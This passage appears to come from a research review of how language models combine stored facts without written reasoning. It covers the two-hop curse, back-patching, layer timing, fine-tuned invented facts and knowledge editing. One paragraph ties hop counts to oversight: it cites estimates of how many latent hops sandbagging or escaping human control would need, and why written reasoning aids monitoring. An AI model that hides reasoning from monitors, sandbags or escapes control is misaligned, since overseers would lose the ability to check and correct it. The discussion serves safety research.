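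The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. To stop them from using stored knowledge, Detkov and colleagues replaced every entity's name with an invented one and mixed in 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. Every model answered all the two-hop questions and at least 94 per cent of the three-hop ones correctly. Kimi's accuracy then fell with chain length, from 99 per cent at three hops to 81 at four, 58 at five and 29 at six, and DeepSeek did no better than chance by five hops.

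The third condition stated the facts in the prompt under their real names, with real decoys. At six hops, accuracy was 36 to 71 per cent, compared with 4 to 29 per cent for invented names and 2 to 6 per cent from memory. Having the facts both in memory and in the prompt evidently helps. Real names may also let a model discard implausible candidates or use an association between the start and end of a chain, so some of the extra accuracy may not come from following each step.

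To limit such associations, Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked any two entities that were not neighbours in the chain, or in which an entity appeared in the name of an earlier one. This filter is weaker than the one Yang and colleagues used, because two entities can appear together on many web pages without a direct link in Wikidata. For example, an article about Jaws could easily answer one of the paper's questions, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The scores from memory may therefore overstate how often the models used both facts.

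A second test shows that models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked models to name a point a given number of steps from a starting point. The three model families named a direct neighbour 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Twelve other open models, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern. This task is harder than following a chain of facts for at least two reasons. The connections have no labels showing which one to follow, and a model must rule out points it could also reach in one step.

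*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed to combine two invented facts they had learned through fine-tuning, though they could sometimes combine one such fact with a fact from ordinary training.

### GPT-6 Astra

Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts. He instructed the models to give the final answer in their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every reply. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

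Four of the prompts ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The airport of a capital city is named after the inventor, and the prompts differ in how indirectly they identify that city.

| How the prompt identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
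| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for Sol. The percentages come from asking the same question 20 or 50 times, so they measure how consistently a model answers that question. Each model gave 540 replies, but to only 24 questions, and Subramani did not systematically check that both models knew every individual fact. The large difference between the models is good evidence that Astra is better, but with so few questions it is only a rough measure of how much better. Subramani acknowledges that Astra may have answered some questions without going through every step.

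The ladder suggests that each extra description lowers accuracy even when the underlying fact is easy. Einstein's birthplace is well known, but Astra's accuracy fell from 62 to 20 per cent when it had to recall it. Subramani suspects that Astra's gains come from a looped design, in which the network runs the same layers more than once, though Raschka, who writes about machine learning, discusses the design under the heading of rumours.

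Safety researchers follow these scores because written reasoning is easier to monitor than computation inside a network. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* argues that if models struggled with even two hops, the complex reasoning needed to cause serious harm would probably have to appear in writing. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) needs between zero and three hops, and that escaping human control needs many more. Greenblatt doubts that hop counts predict these abilities so directly, because the facts a model would need for such plans are likely to be closely associated, unlike Tesla's age and the periodic table. A model may be able to connect them without the long chains of unrelated lookups in these tests.

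## When the second fact is looked up too late in the network

A transformer runs its layers once for each token it writes, always in the same order. That order could explain why a model that knows who performed "Imagine" and whom Lennon married fails to name Yoko Ono when asked for the wife of the song's performer. Suppose only layer 6 of a 32-layer model holds the link from Lennon to his wife. Layer 6 can retrieve her if the question names Lennon. But if the question mentions only the performer of "Imagine", the model must first identify Lennon. If it does so at layer 12, layer 6 has already run, and the 20 remaining layers do not hold the fact.

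*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts, and the results suggest how training could leave the upper layers without usable facts. On single-fact questions, a linear map from the state at layer 5 predicted the final state almost perfectly. The upper layers were apparently just converting a finished answer into output, so training gave them no practice at looking up a fact such as Lennon's wife. The same kind of map fitted two-hop questions much less well, because the upper layers still had to look up a fact.

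A network can avoid this problem if its upper layers also store the second fact, or if it runs its layers twice. Very long training can produce this extra copy in small models. Researchers first had to find out whether large models with ordinary training do both lookups at all.

### Evidence for each hop

Some months before the shortcut-free tests described earlier, much of the same team looked for the two hops separately. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

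To test the first hop, the researchers applied the logit lens at the last token of the song's title and measured the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of", so that the phrase no longer described him. A model that identifies the singer should give his name a higher probability with the original wording, while one that ignores the description would do so half the time.

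To test the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased the recall of Stevie Wonder:

x → x + α · (gradient of the recall score at x)

They then checked whether the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is again 50 per cent. The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test in three sizes of LLaMA 2, at the layer where the share was highest.

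| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop is strong and grows with model size, while the evidence for the second is moderate and does not grow. In the smallest model, both tests succeeded for 46 per cent of prompts when the song changed and 38 per cent when the relation changed, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Multiplying the two tests' separate success rates gives about 45 and 40 per cent, so on average a successful first hop did not make a successful second hop noticeably more likely.

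The joint rate varied widely by type of question. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 12 of the 52 types had a joint rate above 64 per cent in the tests that changed the entity. One type, which asks for the national anthem of a country identified by its president, exceeded 64 per cent in all three model sizes.

These tests measure only the direction of an effect, so a nudge that moved the predictions slightly the right way counted as much as one that changed the answer. Yang and colleagues also examined one layer at a time, so they may have missed lookups spread over several. They often found signs of both hops, but their results don't explain why the second is less reliable.

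### One question, layer by layer

Biran and colleagues compared when the two lookups happened in two-hop questions that a model got right and in those it got wrong. For each of six models, they drew two sets of cases from their Wikidata questions, after removing the shortcut cases. In the correct cases, the model had correctly answered both the two-hop question and the question about the first fact. In the failures, it had correctly answered both single-fact questions but not the two-hop one. Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, had 379 correct cases and 371 failures.

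They used Patchscopes to read two positions in each prompt. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the first position is the end of "Imagine", where the first description is complete, and the second is "is", from which the model predicts the answer. They copied the hidden state from each layer into every layer of a second prompt that elicits a description, and sampled three descriptions each time. If any description named Lennon, the bridge between the two facts, they counted the bridge as readable at the layer the state came from. They also looked for the first layer at which information from "Imagine" reached "is", partly by blocking attention between the two positions.

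These are the average layers for Llama 3 8B:

| Stage | Correct cases | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge first readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information first passes from "Imagine" to "is" | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Answer first readable at "is" | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In the example, when the model answers correctly, Lennon becomes readable around layer 9, the last token collects information from "Imagine" around layer 10, and Yoko Ono becomes readable at the last token around layer 13 or 14. In a typical failure, Lennon becomes readable only around layer 12, more than four layers after the last token began collecting information from "Imagine". Yoko Ono then becomes readable around layer 17, if at all.

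The middle row is less certain than the others. When the model answered correctly, blocking attention counted as significant only if it made the model lose the right answer. That test was impossible when the model was already wrong, so any change in the generated text counted. This looser test may detect an effect in earlier layers.

In this model, the bridge was readable in 46 per cent of both successes and failures, so the two groups differ in when the first lookup finishes, not in how often it leaves a readable result. Patchscopes also extracted the right answer from the last token in 40 per cent of failures. However, the method takes three samples for each of many layers, which gives an entity many chances to appear, and a readable answer may still be too weak to determine the model's output.

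Of the six models, Llama 3 8B had the clearest delay. The bridge also became readable later in failures than in successes in Llama 3 70B (layer 29.2 against 27.1) and Pythia 12B (6.3 against 5.0). In LLaMA 2 7B the difference was 0.2 of a layer. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge was readable slightly earlier in failures. A late bridge is therefore a plausible cause of failure in some models, but it cannot fully explain failures in all of them.

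### Back-patching

If the early layers hold the second fact and the bridge arrives after they have run, giving them another chance should help. Biran and colleagues tried this with a method that they call back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at "Imagine" after a later layer, such as layer 12.
2. Run the model on the same question again, and replace the state at "Imagine" after an earlier layer, such as layer 4, with the saved one.
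3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the answer. Layers 5 to 12 now process a state that already represents Lennon, so a link to his wife stored in layer 6 can come into play.
4. Repeat with every other pair of a later and an earlier layer, and count the question as repaired if any pair produces "Yoko Ono".

Patching at "Imagine" repaired 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model, and patching at "is" repaired 36 to 62 per cent. For Llama 3 8B, the repair rates were 39 per cent at "Imagine" and 47 per cent at "is". All four Llama models did slightly or clearly better with the patch at "is", which suggests that failures often arise at the last token as well as from the time the model takes to identify Lennon.

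These percentages are an upper bound on what the method could achieve in practice, because the experimenters needed the right answer to pick the pair that worked. Trying many pairs also raises the chance that one will produce the right answer by accident. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of layers and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each of 496 pairs had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of producing the answer by accident, at least one would succeed 63 per cent of the time. Real pairs are not independent, so the actual chance of an accidental success is probably lower.

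The pattern of successes is some evidence that they weren't due to luck. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at "Imagine" worked best with states from the lower layers, where the model resolves the first hop, and never worked when inserted near the top of the network. Patches at "is" worked best when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones. This is roughly what we would expect from the ordering problem.

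Back-patching also kept every originally correct answer correct, but this test was easy to pass because a question counted as correct if at least one pair of layers preserved its answer. Biran and colleagues do not propose the method for practical use, though they suggest it could become practical if someone found a way to choose the layers in advance. They expect chain of thought to work far better.

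Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, did choose the layers in advance, in models that answer questions about pictures. These questions can also take two hops. Given a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in, a model must first recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. Of 14 such models, 11 recalled fewer facts when the subject was shown in a picture than when it was named, even though the test included only pictures that the model had identified correctly.

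In three models from the LLaVA family, a simple classifier could not reliably tell what a picture showed until the middle or late layers. The early feed-forward layers, which the text-only versions of these models use to recall facts, had run by then. The researchers took 100 questions for each model that it got wrong and its text-only version got right, and compared three repairs:

| Repair | Questions repaired |
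|---|---|
| Back-patching between fixed layers (for two of the models, from layers 6–16 to layers 1–11) | 13% |
| Early feed-forward outputs from the text-only version, at random positions | 16% |
| The same outputs, at positions chosen for their estimated effect | 35% |

The last result is evidence of the ordering problem, because it came from supplying what the early layers would have retrieved if the model had recognised the glacier in time. Back-patching with fixed layers did no better than the random control. That test used pictures rather than text, so it does not settle how a fixed pair of layers would perform on questions like the one about Lennon, but it is a reason not to expect the 32 to 66 per cent of the original experiment.

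### Supplying the bridge at a chosen layer

A more direct test is to insert the bridge at one layer after another and see when it stops helping. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. For a question about the head of state of someone's country, Shi ran the model on a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan", and saved its state for "Japan" at a given layer. Shi then ran the model on the original question and inserted the saved state at the same layer, at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]".

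Without help, the model completed 3 to 6 per cent of these second hops. Inserting the bridge at any layer from 2 to 10 raised this to 20 to 26 per cent. Naming Japan in the question raised it to 22 to 34 per cent, so the insertion achieved most of the same gain. Inserting the bridge in late layers did not work. In Qwen3-8B, the useful range was layers 6 to 12.

Shi calls this range the start of a reading window. The second lookup begins there, and the model keeps using the bridge for much longer. Blocking attention to the bridge only from layer 24 onwards left Qwen2.5-7B's answers largely intact. A bridge that appears at layer 15 therefore misses the start of the lookup but is in time for the later part. This experiment supplies the right bridge, whereas back-patching searches for a pair of layers that gives the right answer, so luck is a much less likely explanation here. The experiment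 shows that timing matters to the second hop, but it doesn't measure how often a model produces the bridge too late without intervention.

The same idea may apply beyond two-hop questions. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) describes a race between two parallel processes across the layers, one that uses the surrounding text to refine an entity's state and one that uses that state to answer the question. If the question's tokens read the state too early, later refinements cannot affect the answer. The failures in Llama 3 8B fit this description, since the last token began collecting information from "Imagine" before Lennon was readable there.

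The window also helps explain why fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts that it must combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* introduced extra training terms to shape the bridge's state, but in Shi's tests even these did no better than plain fine-tuning.

### A bridge that is too strong or too weak

Finding the bridge can interfere with the answer. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied prompts that put the first hop before the second, such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". A token's state does not depend on later tokens, so the state at "mother" is the same as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother is", where the model is about to write "Maria". That state strongly pushes the model towards "Maria" instead of her spouse's name when the last token reads it from the upper layers.

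Yu and colleagues compared three candidate answers in 568 cases where every entity was a person, using Llama 2 7B. When the question is who Mozart's mother's husband was, the right answer is Leopold, the bridge is Maria, and the third candidate is Mozart's own wife, Constanze. The right answer ranked highest in 52.3 per cent of cases, the bridge in 42.4 per cent, and the first person's own relation in 5.3 per cent. In the failures, the last token read the state at "mother" around layer 28, which left only the last few layers to use it. Those layers made Leopold more probable, but they raised Maria's probability more. Yu and colleagues think this partly agrees with the ordering account, because the bridge arrives late, but the upper layers hold some of the knowledge needed for the second hop, and the bridge outcompetes the answer.

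Their remedy is to add an attention component called back attention. After the model processes the prompt once, the component feeds information from the higher layers into layer 6 for a second run. The researchers trained it on several sets of questions. On two-hop questions from the dataset of Biran and colleagues, accuracy rose from 11.5 to 47.8 per cent for Llama 3 8B and from 8.8 to 40.1 per cent for Mistral 7B. For the Mozart question, the component learned to take the state at "mother" in layers 27 to 30 and feed it into layer 6 at the last token.

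In effect, the network selects its own back-patch without access to the answer at test time. This is stronger evidence than back-patching provides that a model's early layers can use a bridge entity found late. However, the gain combines the effects of a second run and practice on two-hop questions, so it shows level 3 access at best on the four-level scale.

A bridge can also be too weak by the time it reaches the last token. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, built a dataset on the same pattern in five languages. Llama 3.1 70B had stored both facts for 10,059 English questions that passed the shortcut checks, but it answered 6,521 of them (65 per cent) incorrectly. Each attention layer contains many heads, which move information independently of one another. The researchers looked for heads that mattered when the model had to infer the bridge but not when the question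 named it. In the two large models they studied, disabling the most general group of these heads harmed two-hop answers 39 to 89 times as much as disabling random heads.

They then strengthened the heads' output on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. In the best case this corrected 51.7 per cent of the failures, with no training and no extra layers. The upper layers must have been able to complete the second lookup in those cases once the signal was strong enough. The choice of questions made this result more likely, because the model had already answered all of them correctly in English. A question that a model fails in every language may well fail for a different reason, such as a missing fact in the upper layers.

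### Answers that appear before the bridge

All these accounts assume that the model finds the bridge first and then the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using two-, three- and four-hop questions with GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, along with all the single-hop questions behind them, and used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity was readable.

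For Llama 3 8B, the average layers were:

| Question length | First bridge, at the source entity | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge becomes readable well before the answer, as Biran and colleagues found. On three-hop questions, the answer appears slightly after the first bridge but before the second, which was first readable at layer 7.4. On four-hop questions, the answer appears before the first bridge. A strict sequence of lookups cannot produce the order seen on three- and four-hop questions, because each lookup needs the result of the one before.

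Liu and colleagues also counted individual questions in which both the answer and the first bridge entity were readable. The answer came before the first bridge in 37 per cent of two-hop questions, 46 per cent of three-hop questions and 70 per cent of four-hop questions. The effect therefore occurs in some two-hop questions, even though it does not appear in their average.

They explain it with what they call a probabilistic recall-and-extract framework, which extends the account of single-fact recall by Geva and colleagues. They add a second source of candidates for attention to select from. Besides those recalled at the source entity, the shallow layers recall some from the context that has built up by the last token, which can suggest a likely answer before the model has worked through the chain. The probability of the right answer is a sum over routes:

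P(answer) ≈ P(chain) · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ + P(direct) · d + other routes

Here P(chain) is the probability that the model goes through the bridges, p₁ to pₙ are the chances that the individual lookups succeed, and d is the chance that direct recall gives the right answer. If each lookup succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the chain works for 64 per cent of two-hop questions but only 41 per cent of four-hop ones. Direct recall does not have this built-in decline, so it should account for a larger share of correct answers as the number of hops grows.

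To see whether the early guesses affect the output, the researchers inserted corrupted states at different positions in an otherwise normal run. In GPT-J, corrupting the shallow layers at the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting the source entity, especially on longer questions. The same corruption did much less damage in Llama 3 8B. The early guesses therefore seem to matter more in GPT-J, the weaker model.

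The evidence for inversion has several weaknesses. Both models are small, and only Llama 3 8B shows the answer ahead of the first bridge on average. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions was first readable at layer 9.5, about four layers after the first bridge. Patchscopes is also noisy in shallow layers, where it tends to generate common names, such as those of countries and cities, that can match the right answer by chance. After Liu and colleagues filtered out the outputs least related to the question, the answer's lead over the bridge on four-hop questions fell from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. Some of the inversions may also be shortcuts, which the framework treats as one of the normal routes.

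If the framework is right, back-patching may work because a state from a deeper layer strengthens the early guess at the answer. Its inventors' explanation is that the state gives the early layers a second chance to look up Lennon's wife. The repair rates fit both explanations. Shi's experiment favours the inventors' sequential explanation, at least for two-hop questions, because the state that Shi inserted came from a sentence that mentioned only the bridge.

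### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A model can use sequential lookup and direct recall together on a single question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers from 30 million features, components that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. They then graphed how these features influenced one another in producing the answer.

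The graph contained a true two-hop route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". It also contained a shortcut directly from Dallas to "Austin". Both routes favour the right answer, so you could not tell from the answer alone which one the model had used.

The replacement model only approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features stayed almost unchanged. They also ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland and found the corresponding features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".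 The shortcut from Dallas to Austin was still available, but the California features overrode it.

This is the clearest demonstration in a commercial model that a bridge entity can determine a two-hop answer. Lindsey and colleagues present it only as proof that the mechanism exists, not as a measure of how common it is. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from among the successes. The facts about Dallas and Texas are also easy. When the researchers swapped in places that were not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer, which suggests that such places fit less naturally into the mechanism the model uses for state capitals.

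## Combining facts taught by fine-tuning

Two-hop scores on real facts are hard to interpret because models can use shortcuts. Using facts about invented people rules these shortcuts out. Suppose a model learns from separate documents that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. If it can then name the city where Russ's spouse was born, it must have combined the two facts.

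The example of Russ and Hay comes from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a paper by Balesni, Korbak and Evans that reports four experiments on fine-tuned models. The paper's original title gave the failure its common name, the two-hop curse.

### Two invented facts in separate documents

The first experiment used 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city. The training data included questions about both facts in every chain. For 450 of the chains, it also included the two-hop question, answered both immediately and with written reasoning. With 30 paraphrases of each, this made 68,580 question-answer pairs. The test asked two-hop questions about the other 243 chains to see whether practice on some chains teaches a skill that works on the rest, which is level 3 access on the four-level scale.

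Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts, and they could answer the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also compared the probability of the right city with that of a city taken from another question. The two probabilities were almost the same throughout training, so there was no sign that the models ranked the correct answer just below their top choice.

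Removing the two-hop examples did not change the result. Without the examples of written reasoning, the models became worse at reasoning in writing, but their immediate answers stayed at chance whatever the mixture of training data.

The design may have done too little to make the models learn the skill. Each spouse appears in only two facts and at most one two-hop question, and memorising 450 answers may be easier than learning a general procedure. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge this and add that nobody knows whether ordinary training text provides a better ratio.

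### Putting the facts in the right layers

Balesni and colleagues point out that storing facts in the wrong order of layers cannot fully explain why models fail to combine them. If each fact were stored in a random layer, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50 per cent.

Their second experiment nevertheless forced the order in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 with all other layers frozen, then the second facts into layers 12 to 24, and finally trained the whole network on two-hop questions. They went through these stages twice so that the model would not forget what it had learned in the earlier ones. The probability of the right answer rose slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also left the model worse at single facts and written reasoning than the one in the first experiment.

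The researchers also tried to make the model identify the spouse on the way to the answer. They added a training term that rewarded the network based on its state after layer 10 at the end of "Russ's spouse". In one version, the state had to predict the word "Hay", and in the other, it had to resemble the input vector for "Hay". Neither version raised two-hop accuracy. The model learned to produce the right bridge for the training questions but not for the test questions, so the experiment does not show whether a correct bridge would have helped.

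### Facts that share a document or a prompt

In the third experiment, the two facts about each chain always appeared in order in the same training document. Llama 3 8B now answered some of the held-out two-hop questions immediately. Unimportant details between the two facts, such as Russ's height and love of bouldering, barely affected accuracy. Putting facts about three other couples in between lowered accuracy, and facts about ten other couples reduced it to chance, although the model still gave the right answer a higher probability than a random one.

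These successes are weak evidence that the model combined facts. When "Russ" and "Showing" appear in the same document, next-token training can link them directly, and Balesni and colleagues suggest that this is why the set-up works. A document that covers Russ's couple and three others contains four cities, so a model that had learned only which cities appear with Russ would be right a quarter of the time, well above chance for the whole set of cities.

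Putting the facts in the prompt also worked, without any fine-tuning. The prompt listed the relevant chain and ten others in random order.

### One invented fact and one natural fact

The fourth experiment tested whether a model could combine an invented fact with one from its ordinary training. For example, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked it who created her favourite language. The model had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala. The researchers built 17 sets of about 20 such facts, on subjects from programming languages to countries of birth, and trained a separate model on each. The fine-tuning included no two-hop questions.

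The models recalled more than 99 per cent of the new facts and answered about 65 per cent of questions about the real entities. They answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions immediately, well above chance, though accuracy varied widely with the type of entity. A model that always combined the facts it knew would have scored close to 65 per cent, so these models answered roughly three in ten of the two-hop questions for which they knew both facts.

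Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence of latent reasoning. Nobody had written about these people, so the models could not have memorised the answers. A small leak is possible in one set, where Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But a surname gives no clue to a person's favourite programming language.

### Can an entity learned as an answer be used as a question?

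Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the bridge entity. In training, "Hay" is the output of one fact ("Russ is married to Hay") and the input to another ("Hay was born in Showing"). Training doesn't force the network to represent Hay the same way in both roles, so an internal state that makes the model write "Hay" may be useless for looking up Hay's birth city. Written reasoning avoids the mismatch because it turns the output into an ordinary input token. Wang and Sun explain the reversal curse by the same kind of inconsistency.

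The fourth experiment counts against the simplest version of this idea. The model learned "Scala" only as the answer to a question about Hassan-Virtanen, yet it could sometimes use Scala to look up Odersky. The hypothesis could still hold if the mismatch depends on how the entity appeared in earlier training. Ordinary text mentions Scala many times, both as something to predict and as the start of further facts, so the model may already have a representation that works in both roles. Hay, by contrast, is new to the model and has appeared in only two facts. Balesni and colleagues found the result surprising and did not explain the difference.

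Shi tested the hypothesis more directly, by changing what fine-tuning writes at the bridge. While teaching a model that someone is now a citizen of Japan, Shi added a training term for the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]":

extra loss = ‖state at the end of the phrase − target‖² / ‖target‖²

In the main version, which Shi calls LEGIBLE, the target is the original model's state when it reads "Japan" in "This is about Japan". A second term keeps the states for a few other people unchanged. The training data contain no two-hop questions.

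Shi then replaced the target and kept everything else the same. Shi tested the models on 213 two-hop questions whose first fact had changed, such as "Who is the head of state of the person's country?" The table shows the range across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Target for the bridge | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 30% |
| The vector that makes the model write "Japan" | 22–23% |
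| The input vector for the word "Japan" | 25–27% |
| The model's state when it reads "Japan" | 62–71% |

This strongly supports the hypothesis, because making the model more likely to write "Japan" did not help, while making the phrase resemble "Japan" as the model reads it doubled the score. Ordinary fine-tuning also seems to leave the second lookup intact. When Shi replaced only the bridge's state in a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from below 30 per cent to about 55 per cent. Inserting the wrong country gave at most 20 per cent.

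Shi also ran LEGIBLE on Balesni and colleagues' mix of invented and natural facts. Llama 3 8B's two-hop accuracy rose from 17 to 49 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when the question named the real entity. The two training terms from their second experiment left accuracy between 16 and 22 per cent. However, LEGIBLE depends on an entity that the model can already read. It has nothing to copy for Hay, so it cannot show why models fail when both facts are invented.

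### What ordinary training has to supply

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) attributes a model's ability to draw conclusions from a new fact to three groups of components, together called extractive structures. Suppose a model learns through fine-tuning that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is then asked what language people in his city speak. One group stores the new fact as a change in its weights. A second group, earlier in the computation, recognises John Doe and queries the stored fact. A third group, later in the computation, takes "Tokyo" and retrieves "Japanese". Pretraining has to build the second and third groups, because fine-tuning on the new fact alone does not train the network to form them.

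They tested new facts in both positions, using OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. The new fact came first in questions like the one about John Doe's city. It came second when the model learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and was then asked who is mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. They froze different layers during fine-tuning. The table gives the average position of the right answer in the model's ranking of the options, where 0 means the right answer always came first.

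| Frozen layers | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.5 |

The model recalled the single facts perfectly, whichever part of the network was trained. But a new fact stored in the early layers helped mainly with questions that needed it in the first step, and one stored in the late layers helped mainly with questions that needed it in the second. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which copies parts of a fine-tuned model into the original, also finds two ways that the model retrieves a new fact, one at the entity's tokens and one at the last token.

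Balesni and colleagues tried to store invented facts in the right order by putting the second facts in layers 12 to 24 of Llama 3 8B, with the last eight layers frozen. In OLMo, the last eight layers were the ones that mattered for a fact needed second. Freezing them may be why the attempt failed, but the models differ.

Feng and colleagues propose that extractive structures form when a model reads a consequence of a fact it already knows, because it can then reduce its error either by memorising the consequence or by learning to derive it. To test this, they assigned a random animal to each city in a set and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on facts and consequences about one group of people, then taught the models only the "dax" facts about new people and tested whether they could infer the "wug" consequences.

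Models trained on the facts first, or on facts and consequences mixed together, generalised to the new people. Models trained on all the consequences before the facts did much worse, though they had learned the training sentences just as well. They still generalised a little, which the proposal does not explain.

In a further test, the researchers isolated the weight change from learning the consequences and added it to a model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the right animal for the new city improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 in a control. The weight change must therefore have contained a reusable step from city to animal, along with some memorised answers.

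This account fits the results of Balesni and colleagues. Ordinary text gives a model plenty of practice in going from Scala to its creator. In the "dax" experiment, training questions about other people in Tokyo had already required the step from Tokyo to the tiger. But Russ was the only person married to Hay, so no training question had required the step from Hay to Showing as the second half of a chain. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* similarly reports that models combined facts reliably when the second hop followed the pattern of the training data and always failed when it did not.

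Feng and colleagues used a narrow range of entities, nearly always people and cities, and their models often generalised only at certain learning rates.

### Editing one fact and missing its consequences

Knowledge editing methods correct individual facts in a model by making small changes to its weights instead of retraining it. ROME, by Meng and colleagues, treats a feed-forward layer as a key-value store. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers, and MEND trains a second network to compute the weight changes.

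Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested whether editing a fact in a model also changes its answers to questions that depend on that fact. After an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, a model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. Their main test set has chains of two to four facts, with one to four of the facts in each chain replaced by invented ones. They kept only chains for which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall every original fact, and they counted a chain as correct if the model correctly answered at least one of three phrasings of the question.

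| GPT-J after | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop, immediate answer | Multi-hop, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (original answers) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After a MEMIT edit, the model gave the new fact almost every time but could rarely use it. Unlike the invented facts of Balesni and colleagues, the edited facts remained hard to use even when the model reasoned in writing. This may be because these editing methods fit an edit to one short prompt, while written reasoning requires the model to recall the fact in its own words.

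*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) looked at a wider range of an edit's consequences. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, that person should also have Prince as a sibling, and the professions of Prince's siblings should now include the new sibling's. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, the answer for "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records" should change too. Other facts, such as who his mother is, should stay the same. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, tests all of these, and counts only edits that worked and questions whose underlying facts the model knew beforehand.

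The three editing methods had average accuracies between 38 and 66 per cent, depending on the model and the set of facts. Those averages include an easy test of whether the edit also applies to another name for the same person, on which accuracy was always at least 86.8 per cent. On GPT-2, ROME got 26.5 per cent of the logical consequences right and about 38 per cent of each kind of two-hop question.

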